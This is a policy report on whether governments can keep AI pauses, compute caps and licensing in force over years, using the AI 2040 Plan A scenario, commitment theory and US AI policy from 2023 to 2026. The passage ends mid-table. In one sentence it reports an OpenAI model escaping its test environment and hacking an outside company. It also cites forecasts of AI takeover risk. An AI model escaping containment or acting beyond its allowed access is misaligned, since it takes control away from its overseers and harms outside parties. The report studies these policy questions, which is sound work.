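# Whether governments can sustain AI restraint through elections, recessions and backlash

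## What AI restraint is and how long plans need it to last

AI restraint is a government rule, or an agreement between governments, that limits how fast, how far or under what conditions anyone develops advanced artificial intelligence, and that places some burden on those it binds. The definition includes the burden because a rule that only requires companies to do what they would have done anyway doesn't restrain them, and governments have little reason to abandon it. Most proposals apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In July 2026 these included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and within months their successors had replaced them.

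People who want restraint mostly worry about superintelligence, AI that would be better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, ranked the dangers in an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare. He put loss of human control first, then the concentration of power in whoever owns the systems, then a third world war, mass unemployment and terrorists with biological weapons. AI companies already use their models to write much of their code, and he argues that once models can do all of the research, each generation could build the next faster than people can check the result. Kokotajlo thinks humans would probably lose control in such a race, and he finds even the 10% chance that some of his critics would accept frightening. Slowing down would give people more time to solve the problem.

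Opponents of restraint point first to rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, arguing that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Karp has a financial interest in this view because Palantir sells AI to militaries, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Opponents also object that a slowdown would postpone AI's benefits. The blogger Scott Alexander favors slowing AI, yet he grants in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that blocking technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, and that even small doses have brought avoidable poverty and death. Semafor reports that other opponents, the accelerationists who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismiss the idea that superintelligence must end in disaster.

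Some forms of restraint are cheap. Disclosure rules such as California's SB 53 let a developer build what it likes but require it to publish information about it, which mostly costs staff time. Developers may still fail to comply. The watchdog group The Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by releasing its Grok 4.5 model without transparency reports, according to *AISN #77*, a summer 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Testing before release costs more, because a finished model earns little while evaluators examine it. In the early summer of 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" for about two weeks at the US government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities.

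Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's permission to train a model, sell it, or buy the chips for it. A compute cap is blunter because it limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model, however well they behave. That computing power is usually counted in FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps a chip performs. A full pause is the strictest measure and stops the training of more capable models, though companies can usually keep running and selling the ones they have. This order of strictness is rough, since a strict licensing office could easily burden a company more than a generous cap would.

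### Adopting restraint and keeping it

Most of the argument about these measures is over whether governments will adopt them. Whether governments will keep them is a separate question, since a frightened government might well adopt a severe rule in a month and drop it two years later. Durability here means the chance that a commitment is still in force and still constrains behavior after a stated number of years.

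Commitments can end by reversal, lapse or dilution. In a reversal, the government that is bound openly repeals, revokes or withdraws from the commitment, as the United States did in 2018 when it left the nuclear deal with Iran a little over two years after the deal took effect. A commitment lapses without any decision when its term runs out and nobody renews it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired this way in 2026, although Russia had already suspended its part in 2023. Dilution leaves the commitment on paper while the government delays, narrows or fails to enforce it. For example, if California ignored every complaint like The Midas Project's, SB 53 would still be law but would restrain very little.

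A party can also break the rule secretly, for instance by training a model on hidden chips while claiming to comply. That is a problem of detection. This report is about reversal, lapse and dilution, which happen more or less in the open, as when a government repeals its own pause, so inspectors offer little protection against them.

### The spans that published plans require

The most detailed plan for long restraint is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation, unlike its earlier *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast that ended badly. The plan assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, and describes year by year how the United States and China delay it to 2040.

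*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes a scenario in which a US president proposes a deal to China in 2029, after an election dominated by AI, and China accepts. Both countries declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and stop all new training runs while technicians fit the data centers with devices that can show nobody is training. Most other countries join within the year. Training resumes in 2030 under shared rules that require developers to do their research publicly and new computing power to be easy to destroy if the deal fails. Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and the two governments together raise a common limit on AI capabilities. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, they stop raising the limit and spend the following years using these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people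 want. Cautious development toward superintelligence resumes in 2040.

The restraint stays in force continuously for eleven years but changes form several times, each time at some point in the US election cycle.

| Year | In the Plan A scenario | In US politics |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Deal with China; all new training stops | President elected in 2028 takes office |
| 2030 | Training resumes under shared rules | Midterm elections |
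| 2032 | Common ceiling on capabilities still rising | Presidential election |
| 2035 | Pause at the level of top human experts | Campaign for 2036 begins |
| 2036 | Pause continues | Presidential election |
| 2040 | Climb toward superintelligence resumes | Presidential election in November |

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), presenting an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, note that the 2035 pause may continue indefinitely past its planned end date if alignment is still unsolved. Kokotajlo told them he was not sure a decade would be enough, and that it probably would not be if humans had to do the research alone.

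Plan A is shorter than fifty years largely because its authors doubt that any deal would survive that long. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, calls collapse of the agreement the biggest risk of going too slowly, and he cites New START and the Iran deal as precedents. He concludes in Astral Codex Ten that the governments should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. An estimate of how long the deal can last therefore sets the plan's pace, and if that estimate is too optimistic, the pace is too slow.

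In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would cap the scale of training with FLOP thresholds, restrict dangerous research, and track AI chips so that each side could check the other. People could still use today's AI applications. The agreement would last until AI development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe, and nobody can say when that will be. Finke's proposal, by contrast, has a five-year term and a two-year extension.

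Plan A would certainly span the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and its restart falls in 2040, the year of another. Any five-year agreement would span at least one presidential election. If Finke's agreement began in spring 2029, its five-year term would span only the 2032 election, and the extension would end in spring 2036, a few months before the next one. If it began a year later, the full seven years would span both elections. Scher and colleagues set no date for their treaty, so the number of elections it would span is unknown.

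Eleven years is long compared with how long governments usually last. Whoever becomes president in January 2029 must leave by January 2037, because the Constitution allows only two elected terms, so Plan A needs at least one successor to keep the deal during its most expensive phase. It probably also needs a successor from the other party to keep it. Since 1953, a party has held the White House for more than eight years in a row only once, from 1981 to 1993. China holds no contested national elections, but Xi Jinping would turn 87 in 2040, and a commitment that depends on one leader may not survive that leader's death or retirement. The deal must also control machines or chips supplied by firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which hold elections on their own schedules.

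A change of government doesn't always end the deal. The START treaties, taken together, outlasted presidents of both parties. The count shows how many chances elections give new governments to reverse the deal.

### The authors' odds and the single-actor objection

Plan A is a scenario its authors do not expect to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report the team's estimate as a 5 to 20% chance of Plan A or something like it. Hamamoto, working from the scenario's supplements, reports a range of 3 to 15% across five authors, who think a near-full-speed race is the most likely outcome, at 25 to 50%. Kokotajlo's own estimate for Plan A rose from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked an outside company in July 2026, according to his host on the Lawfare podcast.

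They recommend the plan because they think the alternatives are worse. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates that a Plan A begun in early 2029 would have a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25% for the race. He says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers, only in the ranking.

These odds are mainly about starting. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the Plan A authors' own analysis puts the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. Multiplying the starting odds by the remaining 52% gives a chance of between about 2% and 10% that governments adopt Plan A and keep it working reasonably well for a decade. This estimate is crude, because the inputs are judgments with no track record behind them and some authors may already have had a lasting deal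 in mind when they gave the starting odds. Still, if the 48% is anywhere near right, even a signed agreement has only about an even chance of working reasonably well for ten years.

Friedman's central objection is that the United States and China may fear the same disaster and still find no division of the gains that both would accept. He adds that the scenario treats the United States as a single actor, in which an alarmed president picks a strategy and the country carries it out for a decade. But private companies own the laboratories and data centers. Congress writes the laws and controls the money, courts hear the property and constitutional claims, states influence construction and energy, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman writes that "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." He also argues that monitoring can reveal whether a country has broken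 a rule but gives it no reason to keep accepting the rule once its leaders, its technology and its relative power have changed.

This simplification is deliberate. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario just assumes the government does what he and his co-authors recommend, and Alexander describes an America that is wise by "narrative fiat" while other countries behave as they really would. That seems a fair way to find out whether a plan would work if somebody tried it.

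Plan A needs the same wisdom from whoever is in office after 2032 and after 2036, and the original president does not choose those people. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an otherwise sympathetic critique published by Forethought, Tom Davidson writes, "Presidents will change. Popular support for a pause may wane."

The divided government that Friedman describes could also help restraint last. If Congress wrote Plan A into statute, the need for many people to agree would slow its repeal as well as its adoption. A president who imposed it alone could move quickly, but the next president could undo it just as quickly. The scenario's fast start in 2029 looks more like this second, less durable case.

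The plan has a similar gap in how it handles relations between the two governments. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives Washington and Beijing no procedure for settling disputes short of wrecking each other's data centers, and that its authors model institutions as a "point mass" with no inner workings. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better design, and thought even a loose deal would be better than the current race. The reply holds up as a comparison with racing, but it doesn't address what happens if a later president wants to leave the deal.

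Kokotajlo has since moved somewhat toward the critics. He told Lawfare that he may regret a scenario in which almost nothing important happens until the deal with China, and that serious domestic regulation should probably come first. Friedman would also start smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections and domestic laws that can survive a change of leadership. Such narrow obligations would be easier to keep, but according to Plan A they might not slow AI enough to matter.

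## Why governments abandon commitments they meant to keep

A government may make a commitment sincerely and still abandon it. Sometimes its incentives change before it has to follow through. At other times, an election or a change of leader brings in people who never wanted the commitment. Leaders who expect to be tempted to break a commitment can make doing so more harmful to themselves, but this deters a successor only if the successor would be harmed too.

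### Time inconsistency

A promise is time-inconsistent if it was the best one to make but is no longer the best one to keep when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with houses on a flood plain. Suppose a country would be better off if nobody lived on the plain, and the government announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they can work out that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the cost, and that a sensible government will then pay. So they build, and the government puts up dams and levees. It abandons its commitment because the houses now exist, though its aims are the same and it has become no more shortsighted.

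The general version has two periods. Policy in the second period affects what people do in both, because in the first they act on what they expect. The best plan counts both effects. By the second period, people have already made their earlier decisions, and a government choosing afresh has no reason to count its influence on them. Its choice will usually differ from the original plan unless expectations had no effect on those decisions. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments can often do better by following a rule than by picking the best action at each moment. In the flood plain example, a law against building would be enough.

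In an AI pause, AI companies are in the same position as the house builders. Suppose a government announces that nobody may train more capable models for ten years. A company that believes this will move its training teams to other work and stop buying chips for new runs. A company that expects the pause to collapse after the next election will keep its teams together and keep buying chips. If most companies doubt the pause will last, then four years later the industry will be able to resume training within weeks, and its investors will have paid for that ability. The government will then be more tempted to end the pause, partly because companies expected it to end.

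The comparison with an AI pause is imperfect. Once the houses are there, building the dams really is the best choice, whereas the danger that justified a pause might be as large in year four as in year one. A government that still believed in the danger would have good reason to keep the pause. Time inconsistency seems more likely to weaken a pause gradually through small exceptions than to end it outright.

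### Lessons from climate policy

*Implementing Long-Term Climate Policy* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2009) explains the problem with the example of exercise. Someone can firmly believe in a year of regular exercise and still find, on any evening, that skipping the session does almost no harm and frees time for a concert. If they reason this way every evening, they never exercise. A government committed to a compute cap could treat each exemption request the same way, since one medical model slightly over the limit adds very little danger. After fifty exemptions, the cap would still be law but would be so diluted that it limited hardly anything.

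Hovi and his co-authors argue that even a single world government, with no voters and no rivals, would struggle to keep a commitment to replace fossil fuels. The transition probably takes more than half a century, and poverty, financial crises and epidemics will meanwhile compete for the money. The paper identifies two further problems for real governments, domestic politics and the lack of any authority above them.

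At home, leaders have many goals and limited political capital, so they sometimes sacrifice one goal to save another. The hardest measures to adopt and carry out are those that place heavy costs on a few organized groups and spread the benefits thinly over everyone else. AI restraint fits this description closely, because a handful of companies would bear much of the direct cost while the whole public would share the reduction in risk. Hovi and colleagues also point out that a broad target often has more support than the specific measures needed to reach it. Opponents can then defeat the measures one by one while the target stays popular.

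Nobody can force a government to keep an international commitment, and governments seldom agree to create an enforcer. Governments that expect to comply readily accept strong penalties, but those that expect to fall short refuse them, so the others drop the penalties, weaken them or apply them only to countries that hardly needed them. This argument is most convincing for treaties with many members. According to the same article, an injured country can retaliate by itself in trade disputes. An AI agreement led by two powers would resemble a trade agreement more than a climate agreement in this respect.

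In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how retaliation could deter cheating on a pause. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other waits, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. A country that catches its rival cheating does better by restarting than by continuing to wait, so its threat to restart is believable. A 32% chance of catching the cheater in time is enough to deter cheating, because a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 average about 2.5, the same as the payoff from pausing.

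With these payoffs, neither government would want to leave openly, because the other would also restart development and both would fall from 2.5 to 1.0. But Gan chose the numbers for illustration and holds them fixed. They also count AI development only as an expense, leaving out the income from better AI that a pause would forgo. Much of the domestic pressure to end a pause would come from that lost income, so the example is more useful for understanding cheating than repeal.

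Research since 2009 has shifted toward domestic politics. Sprinz and Tørstad (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, reviewed 72 articles from 21 journals. They found that time inconsistency remains a central difficulty and that scholars now pay more attention to fights within countries over who bears the cost. They cite Australia and the United States as examples of time-inconsistent behavior. Because the review reflects what researchers chose to study, it is weaker evidence than a count of why policies failed.

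### Type shift

In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government's aims stay the same. A type shift is a change in those aims, either because new leaders take office or because existing ones change their minds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses this idea to examine how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI. It defines restraint as a promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A government could keep that promise while developing AI at full speed, so only the paper's theory of commitment applies to pauses and caps.

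A government's signal of friendly aims can fail to persuade other countries if the people who sent it may soon be out of office. Standard models of signaling between governments leave this problem out because they assume that each country has a fixed "type", a set of aims that others cannot observe. Under that assumption, a costly signal, meaning an action or promise that requires the sender to give something up, can persuade others that a country's aims are friendly.

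Patell and Guest model acting on distrust as starting a preventive war. In their model, another country will hold off only if the chance that a government with friendly aims turns hostile is no greater than *c*/*V*, where *c* is the other country's loss from starting the war now and *V* is its loss if that government turns hostile.

For a pause, *c* would be what a country loses by refusing the deal, and *V* what it loses if it pauses and its partner walks out, both measured against a deal that holds. If *V* were five times *c*, the country could accept at most a 20% chance of its partner walking out. China might then turn down an American president it considered entirely sincere, because it put the chance of a hostile successor at 30%. A country that could restart quickly would lose less when its partner left, so it could tolerate more turnover in the partner's government.

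Kydland and Prescott observed that a change of administration immediately alters people's expectations of future policy. An opposition candidate who promises to end an AI pause could shift those expectations somewhat before the vote.

### Tying hands and sunk costs

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a government can make its commitments more believable by limiting its own options. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces this idea through American security policy after 1945. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can show they are serious. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will face only if they back down, or they can sink costs by spending something now that they cannot get back.

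A president can tie their hands by publicly and repeatedly telling voters that an AI pause will hold until 2040. The president loses nothing if the pause holds but could be humiliated by dropping it. A government can sink costs by buying a large stock of AI chips and scrapping them on the day it signs the commitment. It loses that money whether or not it keeps its word.

Money spent to signal a commitment is gone whether or not a later government keeps it, so the spending gives that government no reason to do so. It might still show that the signers were sincere, but Patell and Guest doubt even this where the gains from breaking the promise are very large. A government that secretly plans to break its word also wants its rivals to relax, and may be willing to pay even more for this than a sincere one. Scrapping chips also makes restarting take longer, so it partly ties a later government's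 hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, notes that real examples of sinking costs are usually mixed in this way.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, which means arranging to be penalized if they back down. But this method has weaknesses for a long pause. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. A new president who had campaigned against the pause would lose even less by ending it, and would probably please some supporters. A penalty set at a fixed dollar amount would also matter less if AI made the country much richer, so one that looks severe in 2029 could look small in 2036.

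Leaders in China may also face what Fearon called audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer when they back down in front of their own public. *Autocratic Audience Costs* argues that domestic groups can hold leaders outside democracies to account, provided that those groups can coordinate and disapprove of backing down. It is hard to judge from outside whether China's leadership would see the end of an AI pause as a humiliation.

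### The keeping condition

A simple rule of thumb ties these ideas together. Those in office keep a restraint as long as

**perceived risk avoided + exit cost ≥ perceived forgone gain**

The risk avoided is the harm a government thinks the restraint prevents. The exit cost is everything it would lose by abandoning the restraint, including reputation, trade, the other side's cooperation and support at home. The forgone gain is the income, growth or military advantage it thinks it gives up by keeping the restraint.

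Suppose a president rates the danger a pause reduces at 6, the cost of exiting the pause at 3, and the benefit of ending it at 8, on a common scale. The president keeps the pause because 6 + 3 is more than 8. A successor who thinks the danger is half as large gets 3 + 3 = 6 and drops the pause, although nothing about AI has changed. The successor would keep it only if the exit cost were at least 5.

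The word "perceived" matters because leaders act on what they believe. A restraint that works may prevent the accidents that would have reminded people why they wanted it. Each of the main pressures affects different parts of the condition.

| Pressure | Perceived risk avoided | Exit cost | Perceived forgone gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Falls if the winner doubts the danger | Falls if the winner never backed the promise | Rises if the winner's allies want faster growth |
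| Recession | Changes little | Changes little | Rises as voters want jobs and income |
| Lobbying | Falls as companies dispute the danger | Falls if companies weaken the restraint's supporters | Rises as companies advertise the benefits |
| Security crisis | Rises after an AI accident | Falls if relations with the other side have already collapsed | Rises if the armed forces want an advantage |

An election is the most dangerous event because it can change all three terms in a single day. A recession mainly changes one, so a restraint with a high exit cost has a better chance of surviving it. Among crises, an accident with an AI system would strengthen the case for restraint, while a military confrontation with the other party to the deal would weaken it.

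Inertia can keep a restraint in place for some time after a government stops wanting it because, as Hovi and colleagues note, changing an established policy usually takes more political energy than continuing it. Inertia works against a commitment with an expiry date, which lapses unless somebody acts to renew it.

### The odds over eleven years

Suppose a deal restraining AI takes effect in 2029 and has to last eleven years, as in Plan A. The figures that follow are invented to show how the risks combine, since nobody has measured those risks for AI.

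If the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 each have a 30% chance of ending the deal, it has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of surviving both. The 30% could reflect an even chance that the other party wins and a 60% chance that it then leaves the deal. Everything else in the United States, such as a recession, a lobbying campaign or a security crisis, might add a 3% risk each year. Over eleven years, the deal would have a 72% chance of surviving those other risks alone, and about a 35% chance of surviving both them and the elections. If the second country also has a 2% chance of leaving each year, the figure drops to about 28%.

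An 80% chance of lasting eleven years would require a total risk of only about 2% a year. The second country's risk would reach that limit even if the United States kept its commitment throughout. Elections are the largest single danger in this example, but removing that risk entirely, while keeping the other two, would raise the chance of lasting eleven years only from 28% to 57%.

Plan A estimates a roughly 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, which works out to a little over 6% a year. That is lower than the example's average of about 11% a year, but still about three times the rate consistent with an 80% chance of lasting ten years.

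### When the risks are linked

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the risks are independent, so that surviving one election doesn't change a commitment's odds of surviving the next, and trouble in one country doesn't affect the other. Neither assumption is very plausible.

Some links between risks make the simple calculation, which treats them as independent, too pessimistic. Suppose a deal is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 10% chance of reversal at each election, or fragile, with a 50% chance. The average risk at the first election is still 30%, but the chance of surviving both elections is 53% instead of 49%, because surviving the first makes it more likely that the deal is sturdy. The expected risk at the second election then falls to about 24%. Shared causes also raise the overall chance of survival. If one crisis would drive both countries out, counting it once for each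 country overstates the danger.

Other links between the risks make the overall figure too hopeful. Hovi and colleagues argue that the three problems they identify usually reinforce each other. For example, politicians who must win an election within a few years are even more tempted to put off long-term costs. If a recession just before the 2036 election raised the chance of reversal from 30% to 45%, the overall figure would drop from 28% to 22%. Anyone who estimated the recession and the election separately would miss this. The reinforcing links probably matter more than the overlapping ones, because a recession, a lobbying campaign and a skeptical candidate can easily happen together.

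The yearly risk may also change as the deal gets older. At a constant 6% a year, a deal has a 51% chance of lasting eleven years. If the risk starts at 6%, that chance rises to 67% if the risk falls by half a percentage point each year and drops to 38% if it climbs by the same amount.

A commitment could become either more or less secure over time. Each year it survives could make the next safer if each government sees the other complying and the policy creates agencies and businesses with a stake in keeping it. But later years could be more dangerous because the leaders who made the promise retire and public attention moves on. Gan also finds that as computing power accumulates during a pause, a country has less time to respond to a rival's secret advance.

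Some climate measures are hard to undo, which is mostly not true of AI restraint. Hovi and colleagues recommend starting with such measures, since a company that has installed cleaner technology usually has little reason to go back. An AI company that stops training still has its chips and engineers, and restarting may become more profitable the longer it waits. Unless a plan changes this, it would be safer to assume that the risk of abandonment rises over time.

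A rising risk would also make a collapse more likely to come in the deal's last years. In Plan A, a collapse in 2038 would restart the race with AI that already matches top human experts, although researchers would have had several more years to work on alignment.

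## Changes of administration: United States AI policy from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first broad set of federal rules for advanced AI. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. Other American AI policies took different legal forms, including company pledges, an export rule and state laws, and Trump's administration was also hostile to several of them. Their different outcomes give some idea of how much legal form matters when a government changes. But they cover only one handover, between two presidents who disagreed about AI, and every measure cost far less than a pause would.

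### The reporting duty in order 14110

The Biden administration began with voluntary safety commitments, which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection made to the White House in July 2023. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought them notable for explicitly targeting frontier models.

The order also required any company that trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protections against theft of the model, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report as well. None of these rules required anyone to get permission, so they were among the least burdensome kinds of restraint.

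Biden based the duty on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry. For a related measure on foreign customers of American cloud companies, he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to the order's text on GovInfo, the federal document archive. These statutes gave him the power but left him to choose whether to use it, so the next president could reverse that choice without anyone's approval.

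Commerce could have made the duty harder to remove by writing it into a regulation. It proposed one in September 2024, with quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Biden left office. Finishing it that winter might not have helped much, because the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress cancel regulations from the closing months of the previous administration with simple majorities and the new president's signature. In 2025 the Act covered rules published since about August 2024, so to avoid it Commerce would have had to propose the rule, take comments and publish it within about nine months of the order.

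Trump had promised during the campaign to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank. He repealed it along with dozens of other Biden orders, with one signature. In the keeping condition, the forgone gain was tiny, but the exit cost was below zero because dropping the order kept a promise and pleased supporters. Even a restraint that forgoes little gain can be lost in an election if the other party has campaigned against it.

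Three days later Trump signed order 14179, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review all agency actions under Biden's order for conflicts with the new policy. The AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later summarized the plan as a call for "examining and removing onerous regulations".

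### What outlived the order

The AI Safety Institute outlasted Biden's order, although it had looked likely to close. The Commerce Department (2023) announced it within days of the order, as an office that would test AI models and develop standards for their safety. When the department named the institute's first leaders a few months later, it said the institute's purpose was to support the duties the order had assigned. By February 2025 the order had been revoked and the director had left. In June Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". CAISI kept testing models, and the July action plan gave it more of that work, including evaluations of Chinese systems.

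Some of the reasons are legal. The office sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Congress founded in 1901 and which needs no presidential order to work on measurement and standards. Congress had also provided $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in the 2024 budget, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. Lutnick could still have given the staff other work.

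It probably mattered more that the new administration had a use for people who could check whether a model helps someone hack a network or make a weapon. AI companies also had little reason to complain, since the institute couldn't block a release, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let it test their models early. The office survived because it was useful to people who disliked the policy that created it, and its purpose narrowed to suit them.

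The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also survives in state law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use it to define the models they cover, so companies still watch it even though it no longer triggers any federal duty.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban's backers in the Senate tied it to federal broadband money and then tried cutting it to five years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin overstates support for state regulation, because some of the 99 still wanted a ban on better terms. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn fell apart.

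Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over those laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband grants from the states that had them. But a president cannot cancel a state law. Congress can override one, and so can an agency using powers Congress gave it. Otherwise the administration has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

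New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, about a week after Trump's order. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative American Enterprise Institute. A month later, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) described California as still deciding how SB 53 will work in practice.

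The state laws that survived impose fairly light requirements. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut their models down. Colorado's legislature postponed its 2024 law, on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, from February to June 2026. This record is good evidence that a state law can withstand a hostile president, but much weaker evidence that a state would keep a burdensome AI law once its own companies and voters felt the burden, because no state has tried.

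### Oversight returns under the same president

The next change in policy came without an election. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so much better at hacking than its predecessors that the company gave it only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. The Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, then began drafting one of its own.

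The first draft gave the government 90 days to review a new model. Trump rejected it because he worried it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI chief in March, also opposed the draft but dropped his objection once officials cut the review to 30 days.

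On 2 June, Trump signed executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the arrangement authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security, a law journal, pointed out that Trump couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system this way anyway, because he invoked no statute that would support one.

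Biden's 2023 order required companies to report but set up no review before release. Trump's order is not binding on companies, but it bears more directly on whether a model is released, which is the decision that matters. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark for dangerous ability is a stronger basis for reviewing models than anything in the 2023 order. That seems right about the design, but Trump's order may not last, because it has the same legal form as the one he revoked.

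Ten days after the voluntary arrangement began, the government used compulsion. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those living in the United States, access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Access returned about two weeks later, after Anthropic had worked with the government on its concerns (Fortune, 2026).

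Lutnick lifted the restriction by posting that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The toughest federal restraint on an AI model up to then had lasted 18 days, beginning with one letter and ending with another. Congress had granted the underlying power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

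OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 followed on 26 June. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reported that OpenAI complied under pressure but objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default. Officials approved the broad release on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress, on the left, called the result a licensing system in everything but law, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation on the right, called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Axios' *AI+ Government* instead called the approach "shadow AI policy", meaning case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

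At the start of August, officials finished the voluntary framework that the June order required. CBS News reported this in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but had no details of its contents. Five weeks later the White House still hadn't published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

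Secrecy affects how durable a policy is. When Trump revoked Biden's order, everyone could see what had ended and when. If officials stop applying a secret framework, or quietly raise its threshold, the change may have no clear date, and nobody in Congress or the press would know to object.

On 29 September Trump signed another order, which contains no restraint on AI. It replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The companies signed their safety accord separately, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). On the same occasion, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive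 order and industry accord* (2026).

The accord binds Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI to four commitments, including internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, outside audits, and a board committee that reviews progress. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Four of the six companies had also signed Biden's commitments in July 2023, and after three years of orders and repeals the federal government was again relying mainly on a voluntary pledge.

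### What it takes to undo each instrument

The table runs from the easiest instrument to undo to the hardest.

| Instrument | Who can end it, and how | American AI example | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Any signer, by no longer honoring it | September 2026 accord | In effect, first deadlines on 31 December |
| Executive order | The president, by signing another | Order 14110 | Revoked after 15 months |
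| Agency rule | The agency, usually after public comment and with reasons a court will accept; or Congress soon after it is final | AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports | Abandoned after four months |
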